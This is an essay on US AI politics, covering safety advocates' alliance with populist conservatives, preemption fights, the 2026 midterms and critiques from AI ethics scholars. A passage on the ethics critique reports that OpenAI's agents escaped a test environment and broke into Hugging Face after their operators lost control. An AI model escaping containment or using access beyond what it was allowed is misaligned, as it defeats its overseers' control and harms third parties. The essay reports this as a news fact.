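The critics' evidence from the summer is weaker. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, noticed that the group's privacy policy mentioned Action Network, a platform that markets itself to progressives. Berrien, in *Fake MAGA?*, found it hard to imagine a truly conservative group using the platform, and cited organisers who had worked on climate campaigns or turned out voters for Harris. But the group had hired such people to run its outreach to the left, and it may have chosen the software when it still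 had a left wing.

Townhall relayed Fox's findings that a chapter of the Illinois Green Party had organised one of the July protests, that demonstrators in Gilroy, California, carried signs against immigration enforcement, and that several events drew few people. The Dossier's *Astroturf Exposed* (2026) added that the Gilroy organiser had celebrated the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. These facts weaken the group's claim to speak for conservatives, but they hardly suggest that effective altruists staged the protests, because Green Party members who protest against a data centre are acting on their own convictions. Logan Dobson of the consultancy Targeted Victory also claimed, apparently wrongly, that the group's photographs of protesters were AI-generated.

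Responding to complaints about anti-Trump signs, Humans First spokesman Chris Barron told Axios that MAGA had always grown by converting people. None of the protesters interviewed in New Jersey described converting to MAGA.

The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, made the broader claim that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion in six years and had retained half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections "to provide them cover", the Washington Examiner reported. The sum includes grants to nonprofits and left-of-centre political causes, so it does not measure spending on AI policy. If the claim about lobbyists is true, effective altruists did what most interests in Washington do when one party holds power. Paying for access can still mislead lawmakers who assume that a client shares its lobbyist's party. But Kremer had a following long before anyone at the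 centre approached her, and she says that she is not for sale.

### The bus tour and the "America First" platform

Fox News covered Kremer more favorably in August. Parks (2026), in *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*, introduced her as a Tea Party founder whose bus tour would challenge Big Tech on behalf of local communities. Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, described the tour as a complication for Republican candidates in close midterm races.

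The group demanded local control over data centres, protection for electricity customers, and an end to corporate welfare and compulsory land purchase for technology companies. In Boise State Public Radio's *Conservative group calls for transparency, local input on data centers* (2026), Tom Gaitens, a senior adviser, called data centres "an apolitical issue" because everyone uses water and electricity. The issue also suited a group trying to recruit on the right. Pew found that 42 per cent of Republicans thought data centres were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby, up from 24 per cent in January.

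In Utah, another senior adviser, Kylie Jane Kremer, described Humans First as an AI safety organisation that was "not anti-AI" and not even against data centres, Fox 13's *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Box Elder County* reported. Her position is milder than that of many of her local allies, such as Spaziani's protesters, who wanted to stop their data centre altogether.

The bus covered more than 8,000 miles and made over 35 stops in five weeks, according to Al Bayan's *قواعد ترامب تصطدم بعمالقة التقنية وتناهض «الذكاء الفائق»*. It finished in San Francisco with protests outside the offices of AI companies, including Anthropic. The group also issued a 13-point charter that opposed using data centres for unconstitutional surveillance, a demand the audience in the Manhattan church would have agreed with.

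The left coalition might have balked at the "America First AI Policy" platform that Humans First published in mid-October, which included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Amy Kremer also told Fox News Digital that foreign nationals working at AI companies posed a threat to national security. Mint's *AI national security threat* set her remarks beside the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room. Populists and the tech right had split over visas for foreign engineers before they split over AI, so the platform placed Humans First firmly on the populist side. By December 2026, no group had replaced the left coalition in arguing for AI safety among progressives.

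## Is an alliance with the populist right a sound strategy for AI safety?

Safety advocates who work with populist conservatives defend the choice mainly on practical grounds. In 2025 their case rested on four premises:

1. Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, so no federal AI law could pass without them.
2. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, and neither party held that many seats.
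3. An issue that belongs to one party stalls, because the other party starts to oppose it on principle.
4. Voters of both parties worry about AI, so a Republican can support regulation without defying his own voters.

Even if all four are true, the alliance works only if populists can persuade other Republicans, or Trump himself, and keep pressing for protection against catastrophic harm once they have to bargain. People close to AI safety disagree most about those two assumptions.

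### What the midterms did to the arithmetic

Republicans will lose control of Congress in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44. Trump remains president, and AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reported that he vowed to veto the Democrats' bills.

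In the outgoing Senate, a bill that every Democrat supported needed 13 Republican votes to reach 60. In the new one it will need four, or none if Democrats abolish the filibuster. Murray and Miranda report in *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises* that the day after the election, Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, sidestepped a question about abolishing it. Advocates can probably find four Republicans without Steve Bannon's help. Overriding a veto is much harder, because it takes two-thirds of both chambers. Even if no Democrat defected, that would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Populists have never delivered votes on that scale for an AI safety bill, so they would be more useful if they could persuade Trump to sign one.

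The alliance is also less useful as a defence against preemption. In 2025 the moratorium's opponents needed at least four Republicans to remove it from the budget bill. From January, Democrats can keep preemption out of any bill without Republican votes if they stay united, but they may split. The technology industry's main super PAC network has a separate arm for Democratic candidates, and a House Democrat, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, has co-written a bill that would preempt some state laws.

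### Does an issue stall when one party owns it?

So far, safety advocates have got laws on catastrophic risk from advanced AI in states where one party could pass them alone, so the premise that one-party issues stall looks wrong at the state level. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes such laws in California, New York and Illinois, all run by Democrats. Democrats won full control of six more states in November. In heavily Republican Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it in 2026 and plans to bring it back, Keith reports.

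Bullock, who studies the law of AI risk, explains why state laws may not be enough. The Illinois law requires AI companies to hire and pay their own auditors, so auditors would compete by being lenient. The law gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules that might prevent this. California's law lets Elon Musk's company xAI give only a cursory description of how it manages risk. Bullock thinks that only the federal government has the staff and legal authority to do much better. A federal law needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes, so the premise still holds at the federal level.

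But Republican allies do not have to be populists. Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation with two Democrats, and more than two dozen members have joined. Jay Obernolte of California, Trahan's Republican co-author, supported the moratorium that the populists fought.

*Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) argues that AI regulation need not divide the parties, because everyone has an interest in protecting consumers from harm by large technology companies. This argument explains well why the moratorium failed, but it is less encouraging for safety advocates, because legislators can protect consumers without doing anything about superintelligence.

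### What are the voters worried about?

Voters in both parties are uneasy about AI. Large majorities of those who voted in November opposed building data centres in their own communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Pew had already found Republicans turning against data centres, and most Trump voters in the Future of Life Institute's February poll wanted strong oversight of AI. That poll's wording favoured this answer, but voters who were happy with the industry would be unlikely to produce such a result.

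The evidence about how much voters care about AI is mixed. Days before the election, HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) noted that polls did not yet show AI ranking high among the issues that decide votes. Afterwards, Lau and colleagues cited an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But people may well rate a subject as more important when a pollster names it, and the poll combined AI with data centres, which people can dislike solely because of electricity bills.

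Those bills do not deal directly with what safety advocates fear. The Seismic Foundation found that the public ranks existential risk below more personal worries, so a politician who follows voters will deal with electricity, jobs and children first, and may never get to loss of control. Hawley's bill with Mark Warner, for example, would require large companies to report layoffs and hiring due to AI to the Labor Department. The reports would help worried workers, but the bill would not constrain a company training a superintelligence.

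The election may also have made AI a more partisan issue. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats in key races. Republican leaders could respond by competing for these voters or by treating opposition to AI as a Democratic cause. Safety advocates' Republican allies would be most valuable in the second case, because without them the whole party might side with the industry.

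### Leicht's case for a deal with the tech right

Anton Leicht, who writes a newsletter on the politics of AI, has argued against relying on populists since before most of these results were in. In October 2025, Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* proposed that safety advocates make a deal with the tech right instead, in which Congress would pass federal safety rules for the most advanced AI and, in exchange, override some state AI laws.

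Leicht thinks the defeat of the moratorium misled safety advocates about their strength. Child-safety groups, trade unions and safety advocates could all oppose the moratorium because it threatened the laws each group favoured. But a union worried about jobs has no reason to fight for a clause on dangerous capabilities in a new law when it can have a simpler bill about jobs. When a bill is nearly finished, its sponsors will also cut the clause with the least support if that wins over industry or one stubborn legislator, and Leicht expects that to be the clause on catastrophic risk.

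Leicht also expected money to make this worse. Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC, had started with $100 million. He thought it could call congressional offices, remind them of its budget and ask them not to meet safety groups. Scaring politicians away from child safety would be harder, because voters care about it. Groups with popular causes might then decide that safety advocates attracted trouble and stop inviting them.

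Leicht was building on a draft law by Dean Ball, the former White House official who had spoken at the National Conservatism Conference. The draft appeared in Ball's newsletter, as Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. It would require two kinds of disclosure:

- Companies that spend heavily on AI research would have to publish how they test for serious risks and reduce them.
- Companies whose chatbots have many users would have to publish a "model specification", a document that describes how they intend the system to behave, with an annex on what they change for children.

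In return, for three years states could not pass laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. Algorithmic discrimination means unequal treatment or outcomes that automated systems produce for groups protected by civil-rights law. Existing civil-rights and consumer law would still apply to AI, and states could still regulate how schools or therapists use it. Unlike the ban on state laws, the disclosure duties would be permanent.

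Leicht thought safety advocates should hold out for more than disclosure, such as fairly light testing before release. But he told them to leave present-day harms out of the federal rules, because the tech right would lose interest in a bill full of other groups' requests. His deal would therefore leave the concerns of AI ethics scholars to later legislation and, in the meantime, stop some states from acting on them. It would also anger the child-safety groups and unions that had helped to defeat the moratorium. Leicht admitted this, so he wanted negotiators to begin in private and wanted committed organisations to voice only mild objections in public. If the talks leaked, those organisations would have to explain their conduct.

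A week later, in *The Devil You Know*, Leicht added that the tech right's most likely successors were populists with a poor understanding of AI. Members of the tech right have access to a president but few voters, so he expected them to lose influence as AI became a bigger public issue. He was unimpressed by Hawley's evaluation bill, because he saw "floating unlikely bills" as different from governing. A senator can promise strict testing if there is no chance he will have to carry it out or defend its costs. Leicht also pointed out that outsiders can benefit from a divided Republican Party by working with one wing to block the other.

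He makes one exception, conceding that anyone who believes slowing AI in general makes the world safer should want anti-AI politicians in charge. Many safety advocates, including Nate Soares, believe this, and for them a populist's vague hostility to AI is almost as good as a well-designed law. But populists often want to restrict how businesses, schools and families use AI rather than how companies develop it.

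### How well have Leicht's predictions held up?

Leicht was partly wrong about the money. HR NEWS, citing an analysis by The Intercept, reported that the two biggest AI super PAC networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries and then largely stopped. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The industry did beat one candidate it had targeted, but Chow found that its super PACs struggled to turn money into victories. Leicht had also said that money loses much of its power once voters care about a subject, and the election bears that out. His other fear was that congressional offices would stop returning safety groups' calls, which can't be judged from election results.

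He has a better record of predicting which clauses survive, because the children's bills have advanced and the evaluation bill has not. Blackburn's conduct also fits his argument. After reversing her position on the moratorium, she negotiated with the White House over a package combining preemption with children's safety rules, according to IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption*. Blackburn had never opposed federal preemption as such, so she was not betraying anyone. But safety advocates who want to keep strong state laws on catastrophic risk cannot expect her to refuse a good offer on child safety.

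By mid-2026 Obernolte and Trahan had written a draft, the Great American AI Act, that closely resembled Leicht's proposed deal. Large developers would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI systems, would get $100 million a year and the power to license auditors. In exchange, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. A supporter of the moratorium had therefore agreed to real safety rules, as Leicht hoped, without the involvement of any populist.

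Bullock thought the bill was the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but worse than nothing as written, because courts would probably read its preemption clause broadly. He believed most safety advocates would support it or stay neutral if it overrode only state laws that did the same job.

The two representatives introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Other state laws, including protections for minors, would stay in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

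Trahan's position improved after the midterms, although Leicht had warned that waiting for them would shrink the opportunity. After the election she proposed letting states keep stricter laws, and added disclosure and audit duties for AI that helps build its own successors. Obernolte had not accepted these changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him, which would give her a stronger bill but less chance of getting Trump's signature. Fiefia, the Utah Republican, objected even to the original three-year limit on the states, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

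### Would fairness and bias researchers be more dependable allies?

Some supporters of AI safety agree with Leicht that populists are unreliable but think advocates should turn to researchers who study fairness and bias. Those researchers already favour rules for AI companies, and many would support technical safety work and limits on the industry's power. National conservatives have many concerns unrelated to catastrophe, from screens in schools to the suppression of conservative opinions. On this view, their votes are useful for breaking a tie, as in the moratorium fight, but there is little reason to form a lasting partnership with them. Some critics go further and say that much of the populist right puts loyalty to Trump above any principle and would drop the issue if he told it to. They would trust churches more because they think churches will care about human dignity whoever is president.

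China is probably the hardest problem for the populist alliance. If superintelligence is as dangerous as safety advocates believe, a ban in one country is not enough. On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute put Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon on the same stage in Washington, and both attacked the power of the technology companies. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who spoke next, wanted to "quarantine" all American AI from the Chinese Communist Party before the United States turned to domestic rules (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Export controls of the kind Bannon wants might slow Chinese developers, but they would also make it harder to reach an agreement that both governments could verify, which safety advocates need if they want a worldwide halt.

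Defenders of the alliance reply that allies do not have to agree about everything. If a populist wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, his views on screens in schools do not matter, and other people can do the technical research. They add that safety advocates share the populists' complaint about unaccountable Silicon Valley executives and their refusal to sacrifice everything to beat China.

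In 2025, supporters of the alliance could also argue that conservatives had more power than academics who study bias. That argument is weaker after the midterms, because the lawmakers closest to civil-rights groups will control both chambers of Congress. It still has some force while Trump can veto bills.

AI safety advocates could work with both populist conservatives and AI ethics scholars, as the Future of Life Institute has tried to do. Humans First was only briefly a joint effort, which suggests that this is easier through separate organisations than inside one. It also depends on whether the ethics scholars are willing, and many of them have moral objections that would remain however many votes the alliance won.

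### The antitrust coalition

Some on the left and the populist right had already worked together to restrain large technology companies through antitrust law. In April 2025 Bannon called Lina Khan, who had chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden, "one of the more important political figures in this country". By November the coalition had "fallen apart", according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). Khan was helping Zohran Mamdani prepare to become mayor of New York, and Bannon wanted the Department of Homeland Security to investigate whether Mamdani, a US citizen born in Uganda, was in the country legally.

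By the time of the personal quarrel, the companies had settled lawsuits with Trump over their treatment of his content, donated to his White House ballroom and become regular guests there. Many conservative lawmakers had used antitrust mainly to complain about censorship, and that complaint lost its urgency once the companies changed their behaviour towards Trump, even though they were no smaller. The Justice Department approved Google's $32 billion purchase of the security company Wiz that same week. Douglas Farrar, an FTC official under Biden, concluded that MAGA populists had lost their influence over Trump's agenda.

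Brad Littlejohn of American Compass offered Axios two explanations. The uncharitable one was that executives had befriended the White House and were "pulling the strings". The charitable one was that AI was so new and disruptive that officials wanted to stop and rethink how to regulate technology. Either way, people in the administration who agreed with Littlejohn were not advising Trump on AI.

Safety advocates could lose their allies in the same way. AI companies might check users' ages, pay for their own electricity and stay on good terms with the president, and some populists would then have much less to complain about, even though the companies could still build whatever they liked. But fear of losing a job to AI is harder to resolve with concessions than a grievance about censorship, and voters were more worried about AI in late 2026 than Republican politicians had expected a year earlier.

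The comparison is also limited because the antitrust coalition needed federal officials, whom Trump appoints, to bring cases, while the campaign against the moratorium needed only votes in Congress. Populists have done much better at blocking than at getting the administration to act, and federal officials would have to carry out both Hawley's evaluation bill and Trahan's auditing rules. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would oversee much of Trahan's scheme, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

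### Have populists changed what the White House does?

The alliance's first test was preemption by executive order. In early December 2025, supporters of preemption failed to add it to the annual defence bill. Trump signed an order against state AI laws the following week, on 11 December. *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook*, in the conservative Daily Signal, criticised the wider effort as an attempt to strip away state protections without replacing them.

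The order set up the task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An order has less legal force than a statute. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, argued that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months later, states were regulating AI more than before.

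The administration's campaign still had effects. Colorado rewrote its AI law in May 2026 while facing suits from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's wherever they conflicted.

Populists and their allies can claim some credit for keeping preemption out of statute, where it would have been much harder to fight, but they could not stop Trump from signing the order. It is unclear whether they softened it, because no comparison has come to light showing that early drafts contained broader powers that were removed after Bannon or Hawley objected.

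Their clearest attempt to change Trump's mind came in May 2026, when Humans First organised a letter to him from more than 60 of his allies, including Bannon, Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser. They compared the most powerful AI systems to aviation and nuclear technology, and asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" before release, according to Axios' *Scoop*. That is stricter than Hawley's evaluation bill, which has no approval step.

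The letter is also evidence against Leicht's claim that allies have no reason to support safety policy, since it focused on bioweapons, attacks on infrastructure and manipulated financial markets. But a safety organisation had helped set up Humans First, and signing a letter requires much less sacrifice than giving up a child protection clause in a negotiation.

Trump then signed an order that set up a programme to test advanced AI models before release. Bullock describes it as a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, that tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. So the letter's signatories got testing, but not mandatory testing, government approval of models, or any check for bioweapons or financial manipulation. Axios had reported that even officials who favoured testing were backing away from approval.

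The timing does not support the populists' claim to credit either. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and Bullock dates the administration's change of attitude from that announcement. The White House was already considering tighter rules when the letter arrived. Officials alarmed by Mythos would likely issue an order about cyberattacks and put an intelligence agency in charge.

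On 12 June the administration went further and used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime. It resembled the approval power that the letter's signatories wanted, but the administration acted over a specific vulnerability and used powers that Congress had not designed for the purpose.

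Populist pressure may still have mattered less visibly. Trump had allies on the right telling him that testing was compatible with America First, so he could tighten the rules without seeming to give in to Democrats. Showing this would require officials' messages or recollections that mention the letter, or a draft order that became stricter after the letter arrived. A requirement that the letter's signatories wanted and the security agencies did not would be even better evidence, but the order as Bullock describes it contains no such requirement.

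The accord that Trump signed with six technology companies at the end of September looks even less like a populist victory. AP reported that it is voluntary and relies on the companies' internal controls and outside auditors. Two weeks earlier, Bannon had told the crowd in Washington that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", but the accord left the companies in charge of their own supervision. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July is a simpler explanation than populist pressure for why the White House wanted to be seen acting. The companies also had a reason to sign, because a voluntary commitment constrains them less than a law would. Populists might have helped to make inaction look risky before the midterms, but only someone involved in the negotiations could confirm that.

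Days after the election, Trump replaced his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, with Stephen Miller, who designed many of his immigration policies. The change may be the strategy's next test. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Reveals Messy Stephen Miller Prediction* quotes Bannon's forecast of "a lot more of MAGA and populist nationalism". Leicht had warned a year earlier that AI policy might pass to people like Miller.

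In the remarks The Daily Beast reports, Bannon talked about tariffs, the Iran war, deportations and visas for foreign workers, but not AI. If Trump signs a law with mandatory testing while Miller runs his staff, the populists will have a much better claim to credit for it than for anything the White House did in 2026.

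## What do AI ethics scholars and civil-rights advocates object to?

Critics have five main objections to the alliance, and most of them would still apply if it won every vote it sought:

- Safety advocates will drop civil-rights goals to keep conservatives in the room.
- Joint signatures make people who are hostile to minorities look respectable.
- Officials who misuse their powers will enforce the laws that the allies pass.
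- Money and attention will move away from the harms AI does now.
- The ideas behind AI safety are themselves dangerous.

Few AI ethics scholars have directed these objections at the outreach to populist conservatives. Most were criticising safety advocates in general, or Donald Trump's government, so their arguments apply to the alliance only by extension.

### Who has commented on the alliance itself?

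Two scholars have responded directly. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a 4 May episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips of a panel on AI's threat to human existence that Bernie Sanders had hosted the week before. In one clip, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute celebrates what he jokingly calls "the Bernie to Bannon coalition". Alex Hanna, who directs research at DAIR, reacted with "endless screaming". Their guest Nathalie Maréchal, a policy researcher at Northeastern University speaking for herself, agreed that it would be bad if a superintelligence took over and humanity died out. But she said this was not happening, because the danger was "made up", and that she did not know what Bannon thought about it.

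The three spent far more time on Sanders than on Bannon. Maréchal and Hanna respected the senator's earlier positions, especially on labour, and were dismayed that he had come to believe in the danger.

Maréchal also objected to the comparison with nuclear weapons that Sanders had used to argue for a treaty. Nuclear weapons exist and governments have tested them, she said, while nobody has built a superintelligence. She added that people who discuss nuclear war focus on the governments that own the bombs, because nobody thinks a bomb makes decisions. She thinks that talk of AI escaping control shifts responsibility from the people who build, sell and profit from the technology to an imaginary being. Emily Bender conceded that David Krueger, a safety researcher on the panel, sounded as if he was holding the companies responsible, and guessed that this was how safety advocates had won Sanders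 over.

This argument was weaker by the autumn than it had been in May. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Their operators had lost control of them, which is a modest version of what safety advocates had warned about, although the agents were not superintelligent and an ethics scholar can fairly blame the company that built and tested them. Josh Hawley's complaint about executives who refuse to take the blame was similar to Maréchal's.

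Other criticism from these scholars is older than the alliance. Seven weeks before the institute announced Bannon's signature, Bender called predictions of AI doom a kind of bad fan fiction in her newsletter essay *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction* (2025). Later that month, in *Building Worlds Through Better Reading* (2025), Bender and Hanna recalled Bender's objection to the institute citing her work in its 2023 pause letter.

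As far as is known, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres have not commented on Bannon's signature or the wider outreach. It is less clear whether Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who audits the data used to train AI, or the AI Now Institute has taken a position. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, endorsed the same Pro-Human AI Declaration as Bannon, so at least one critic of the industry's present conduct was willing to sign with him.

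### Would safety advocates drop civil-rights goals?

People drafting a joint statement need wording that everyone will accept, and the easiest way to get it is to leave out whatever one side dislikes. Discrimination is an obvious candidate for omission, because Trump's Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, which dealt mainly with algorithmic discrimination. None of the 33 principles from the New Orleans meeting mentions discrimination.

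Maréchal said some progressives in Washington hope to avoid this problem by allying with people who fear extinction and persuading them to care just as much about racism and poverty. These progressives argue that the same policies would address both. Maréchal thinks this is impossible because the danger of extinction is imaginary. She said an advocate could invent a reason why a civil-rights rule would also prevent a machine takeover, but the reason would be false.

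Her conclusion is too sweeping. Independent auditors with access to a company's training data could look for bias as well as dangerous capabilities, and a whistleblower law would protect an employee who reported either. These measures would help civil-rights groups even if superintelligence were impossible. But auditors mostly find what the law requires them to look for, and testing whether a model can copy itself does not show whether a hiring tool rejects black applicants. Someone has to insist that the required audits also cover discrimination, and conservative partners make that harder.

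Hanna's example of a safety bill pushing other work aside was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill about catastrophic risks from AI, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. She said it had "foreclosed a lot of other policy", including policy on discrimination, labour protections and disclosure of training data, but offered no evidence for this. Catherine Bracy, a progressive who works in the state, gives a more hopeful account in *The Critics are Right*. She describes a coalition of more than 40 labour, civil-rights, consumer and privacy groups that has made "a lot of progress" on AI rules in California, though her organisation, TechEquity, leads the coalition, so she has reason to present it as successful. Democrats control California's legislature, so SB 1047 is weak evidence of how working with conservatives would affect other AI policy.

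Civil-rights organisations also have grievances against the Republican Party that have little to do with AI. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, their main national coalition, held its annual technology meeting on 12 May 2026, days after the Supreme Court decided *Louisiana v. Callais*. *AI and the fight for civil rights* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the ruling further weakened the Voting Rights Act and immediately helped Republican efforts to redraw congressional districts. Maya Wiley, the coalition's president, told the meeting that voting rights and technology raised the same question of whether everyone gets to help shape society. An organisation that sees AI policy this way can't simply treat a senator who opposes it on voting rights as an ally on AI. This might be a reason for the coalition to stay out of the safety advocates' alliance, but nobody in Hendrix's account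 discussed that alliance, and the coalition's leaders have not said that this is their reason.

Defenders of the alliance can answer that nobody is asking civil-rights groups to stop fighting over voting rights, and that Congress often passes bills whose sponsors agree on little else. Participants in New Orleans who said other disputes could wait made a stronger claim, which is defensible only if superintelligence is close and dangerous. Most of the disagreement about civil-rights goals therefore depends on the older disagreement about how likely a rogue superintelligence is.

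### Do joint signatures make Bannon respectable?

None of the scholars named so far has argued at length that these alliances make populist figures look mainstream, but the case is easy to make. Bannon signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* alongside Geoffrey Hinton, Mary Robinson and Susan Rice, and the organisers treat the breadth of the list as evidence for their cause. Tegmark told Fortune that the debate used to be "the nerds versus the nerds" and that the criticism had now gone "very mainstream". But if Bannon's presence helps to show that the cause is mainstream, the list also presents him as a mainstream figure. Within weeks of signing, he was questioning the right of Zohran Mamdani, who is Muslim, to be in the country.

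The usual reply is that signing a statement does not mean endorsing the other signatories. Bannon also needs little help from the institute to be heard, since he worked in the White House and has a large audience. This reply works well for his existing listeners, but less well for people who trust Hinton or Robinson and had ignored Bannon, because the list might change their opinion of him.

Sharing a stage with someone is harder to defend than signing the same text, because a speaker can go beyond what the signatories agreed to. Bannon's call to "quarantine" American AI from China at the institute's September 2026 event, for example, does not appear in the text he and the scientists signed.

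The objection also fits some conservative allies much better than others. A pastor or a bereaved parent gains no undeserved respectability from attending an event like the New Orleans meeting. Bracy went to that meeting and had never met 97 per cent of the people there, who included religious leaders, right-leaning influencers and parents who blame AI for the death or injury of their children. She found them "remarkably aligned" on how to govern AI. A mother whose child had died after using a chatbot moved her to tears, and Bracy went home wondering why she had never considered how questions about the soul related to TechEquity's work.

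Bracy's account is one participant's impression of a meeting whose guests the institute had chosen. It describes a progressive who learned from conservatives, but no conservative who changed his mind about immigrants or discrimination.

### Who would enforce the laws?

Spitfire News criticized Humans First after the group's New York town hall. Its reporter wrote that Republican bills need Democratic votes to pass, but that the left rarely has a say in how officials carry out the laws.

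Maréchal (2026) makes this argument most fully in *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy*, published the same day as the podcast. She accuses many people who work on technology policy of behaving as though they still lived in a functioning democracy and judging each proposal separately from Trump's attacks on the rule of law. She calls this "appeasement at best, and fascist collaboration at worst". In her view, a policy that would be defensible under a normal government may be indefensible under this one, because the officials who are persecuting their opponents would also control the new powers and data.

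Maréchal does not mention Bannon, Hawley or the outreach in the essay, and only part of her argument applies to them. Her warning about giving powers to the administration applies to any bill that populists might persuade Trump to sign. But the people she attacks most are technology executives who support Trump or give in to him, and Bannon attacks them too. She ends by asking readers to choose between "MAGA, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the rest of them" and democracy. That choice leaves out people who support MAGA and want to stop Altman.

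Maréchal uses the example of **age verification**, which requires users to prove their age before they use a service. Hawley's GUARD Act would impose it on chatbot companies. Supporters compare it to showing identification at a bar. She thinks the comparison is misleading because a website collects the data, while a bartender looks at the card and gives it back. Users must upload an identity document or have their face scanned to estimate their age. She says such scans are inaccurate for many people, and people can't change their faces if the data leaks.

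The objection then turns on what happens to the data:

1. A company could ask a checking service for a simple yes or no to whether someone is over 18, and the service could promptly delete everything else. Without a law that requires this, many providers will choose whatever is cheapest.
2. The United States has no national privacy law that limits what companies may do with the data, so they may sell it to data brokers.
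3. Government agencies already buy information from brokers that they would otherwise need a subpoena to obtain.
4. The administration could use a record of who visited which sites to persecute political opponents and other groups it dislikes.

Age checks would cover adults as well, because the system can identify children only if everyone proves their age. Spitfire News adds that hackers have already stolen age-check data, affecting tens of thousands of people. Such thefts would remain a risk even under a well-meaning government.

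Maréchal says the parents who want these laws are right to be worried, even outraged, and that age verification would deserve a proper debate if the government and every company involved could be trusted. This suggests that the best reply is to write safeguards into the bill. Congress could require the yes-or-no method, order companies to delete the data and stop federal agencies from buying it. Whether that would satisfy her depends on whether the administration would obey the limits, which she plainly doubts.

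Lawmakers could also separate child protection from identity checks. The GUARD Act would require each chatbot to tell every user that it is not human, which it could do without checking anyone's identity. Civil-rights groups could support that part of the bill while opposing the rest. When the Spitfire News reporter asked Joe Allen about the backlash to age verification laws, he dismissed it as "bullshit".

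Marsha Blackburn sponsors the Kids Online Safety Act with Richard Blumenthal. The version the Senate passed in 2024 did not require age verification, but it would have given social media companies a duty of care, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent particular harms to minors, such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. Officials would have judged whether a company had done enough, so a cautious company might have removed lawful material that those officials were known to dislike.

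Blackburn gave opponents reason to expect this. In an interview with a Christian conservative group that circulated widely in 2023, she named protecting children from transgender influence as a priority for conservatives, then spoke about the bill and about children being indoctrinated online. Spitfire News interpreted this as heavily insinuating that the bill's true purpose was to keep children away from information about LGBTQ people. Her office replied that critics took the clip out of context and that the bill was not designed to target or censor any community. Her office's explanation is possible, since Blackburn was listing several priorities, but she went from one subject to the other and talked about indoctrination, which gave listeners good reason to connect them.

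The bill's sponsors responded to such fears in early 2024 by taking enforcement of the duty of care away from state attorneys general, some of whom were hostile to transgender people, and leaving it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Several LGBTQ organisations then dropped their opposition. Joe Biden's appointees led the commission at the time. Trump's appointees lead it now, and in July 2026 it proposed that federal rules should override laws like Colorado's. The change was meant to protect LGBTQ teenagers from hostile state officials, but today it would leave enforcement to an administration they have more reason to fear. This supports Maréchal's point that the safety of a law depends on who is in office.

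K. Sabeel Rahman raised a similar question about an earlier left-right alliance against Big Tech, when he was president of the progressive think tank Demos. In Bowles, in *Fighting Big Tech Makes for Some Uncomfortable Bedfellows*, he says progressives should be sceptical of their new conservative allies, and asks who would moderate content and whether the allies were "coming in good faith". Both sides wanted to take power from the companies, but they still had to agree on who would receive it. Rahman was not talking about AI, but the question is a useful test for the bills that safety advocates and populists support, and the answers differ:

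| Measure | Who gains power |
|---|---|
| Hawley's evaluation bill | The Secretary of Energy, who could demand companies' code and model weights |
| GUARD Act | The Justice Department, which would prosecute the new crimes |
| Kids Online Safety Act (2024 version) | The FTC, which would enforce the duty of care |
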